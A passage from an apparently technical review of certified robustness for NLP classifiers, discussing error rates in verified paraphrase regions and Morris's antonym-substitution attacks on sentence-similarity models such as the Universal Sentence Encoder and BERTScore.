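Casadio and colleagues report this as an error rate of 0.09%, or 3 out of 3,400, and conclude that the problem exists but does not seem severe. But the 3,400 includes regions that failed verification. Only about 744 passed, so the rate among verified regions is closer to 0.4%. That is still low, and some of the unwanted sentences had doubtful labels. One negative training example was "are robot you you a", which resembles a scrambled version of a positive question.

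This count leaves out a larger source of error. The unwanted sentences were all rewordings of negative examples, but rewording a positive example can also change its class. When two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot task, one judged the label wrong for 20% and the other for 24%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Vicuna changed "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which is no longer about being a robot. If such a sentence helps to define a box, the proof covers it and it counts as a success.

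Casadio and colleagues recommend that every verification paper report the volume of its regions, the share of new rewordings that fall inside them, and the share of regions that contain unwanted sentences, along with the share of regions verified. All of these measures would also make sense for transport balls.

Their boxes also suggest a way around the problem of "grub". One could certify a small ball around each approved rewording instead of one large ball around "The food was good". A ball with a limit of 0.5 around "The grub was good" covers that sentence and its close variants, but not "The grub was bad", which is 0.76 away. As long as the classifier gives every centre the same label, the union of the balls is a valid certified region. This takes one certificate per rewording and works only for rewordings that somebody has thought of and checked.

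### Fooling the judge of meaning

Checking rewordings by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model to score how close two texts are in meaning. Casadio and colleagues kept rewordings whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.6, but the share they kept depended on the model. They kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions with one model and 82% of the same rewordings with another.

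*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) attacks similarity models directly. The attack replaces words with antonyms from WordNet, uses a language model to keep the sentence plausible, and succeeds if the similarity score stays high after a set number of changes. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use to check that a rewording keeps the meaning, gave the pair a similarity of 0.93. An attack that relied on this score would have counted it as a mistake if the classifier had correctly changed its answer.

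The similarity models were still of some use. At any given threshold, ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks on the similarity models. Morris therefore thinks that most published attacks expose real faults in the classifiers. His test assumes that changing three words to their antonyms always changes the meaning, but this may not always hold, because two reversals can partly cancel out. In one of his examples, a film that "may please those who love" loud pop songs became one that "may displease those who hate" them.

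Morris also tested BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using contextual vectors, so it closely resembles a contextual transport distance. He scored each similarity measure from 0 to 1 on how well it accepted synonym attacks while rejecting antonym attacks. BERTScore did worse than the sentence encoder in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, scoring 0.59 against 0.73 in one case and 0.382 against 0.383 in another.

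BERTScore sometimes did better than the sentence encoder on fixed collections of sentence pairs. In one collection, built by scrambling words, BERTScore scored 0.66 at recognising paraphrases and the encoder scored 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. A plain transport distance would often be close to zero for these pairs, whether or not the two sentences meant the same thing. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better when only one or two words change and worse when more do. A search for the most damaging text is a harder test than a fixed collection, and a certificate has to hold for every text that such a search could find.
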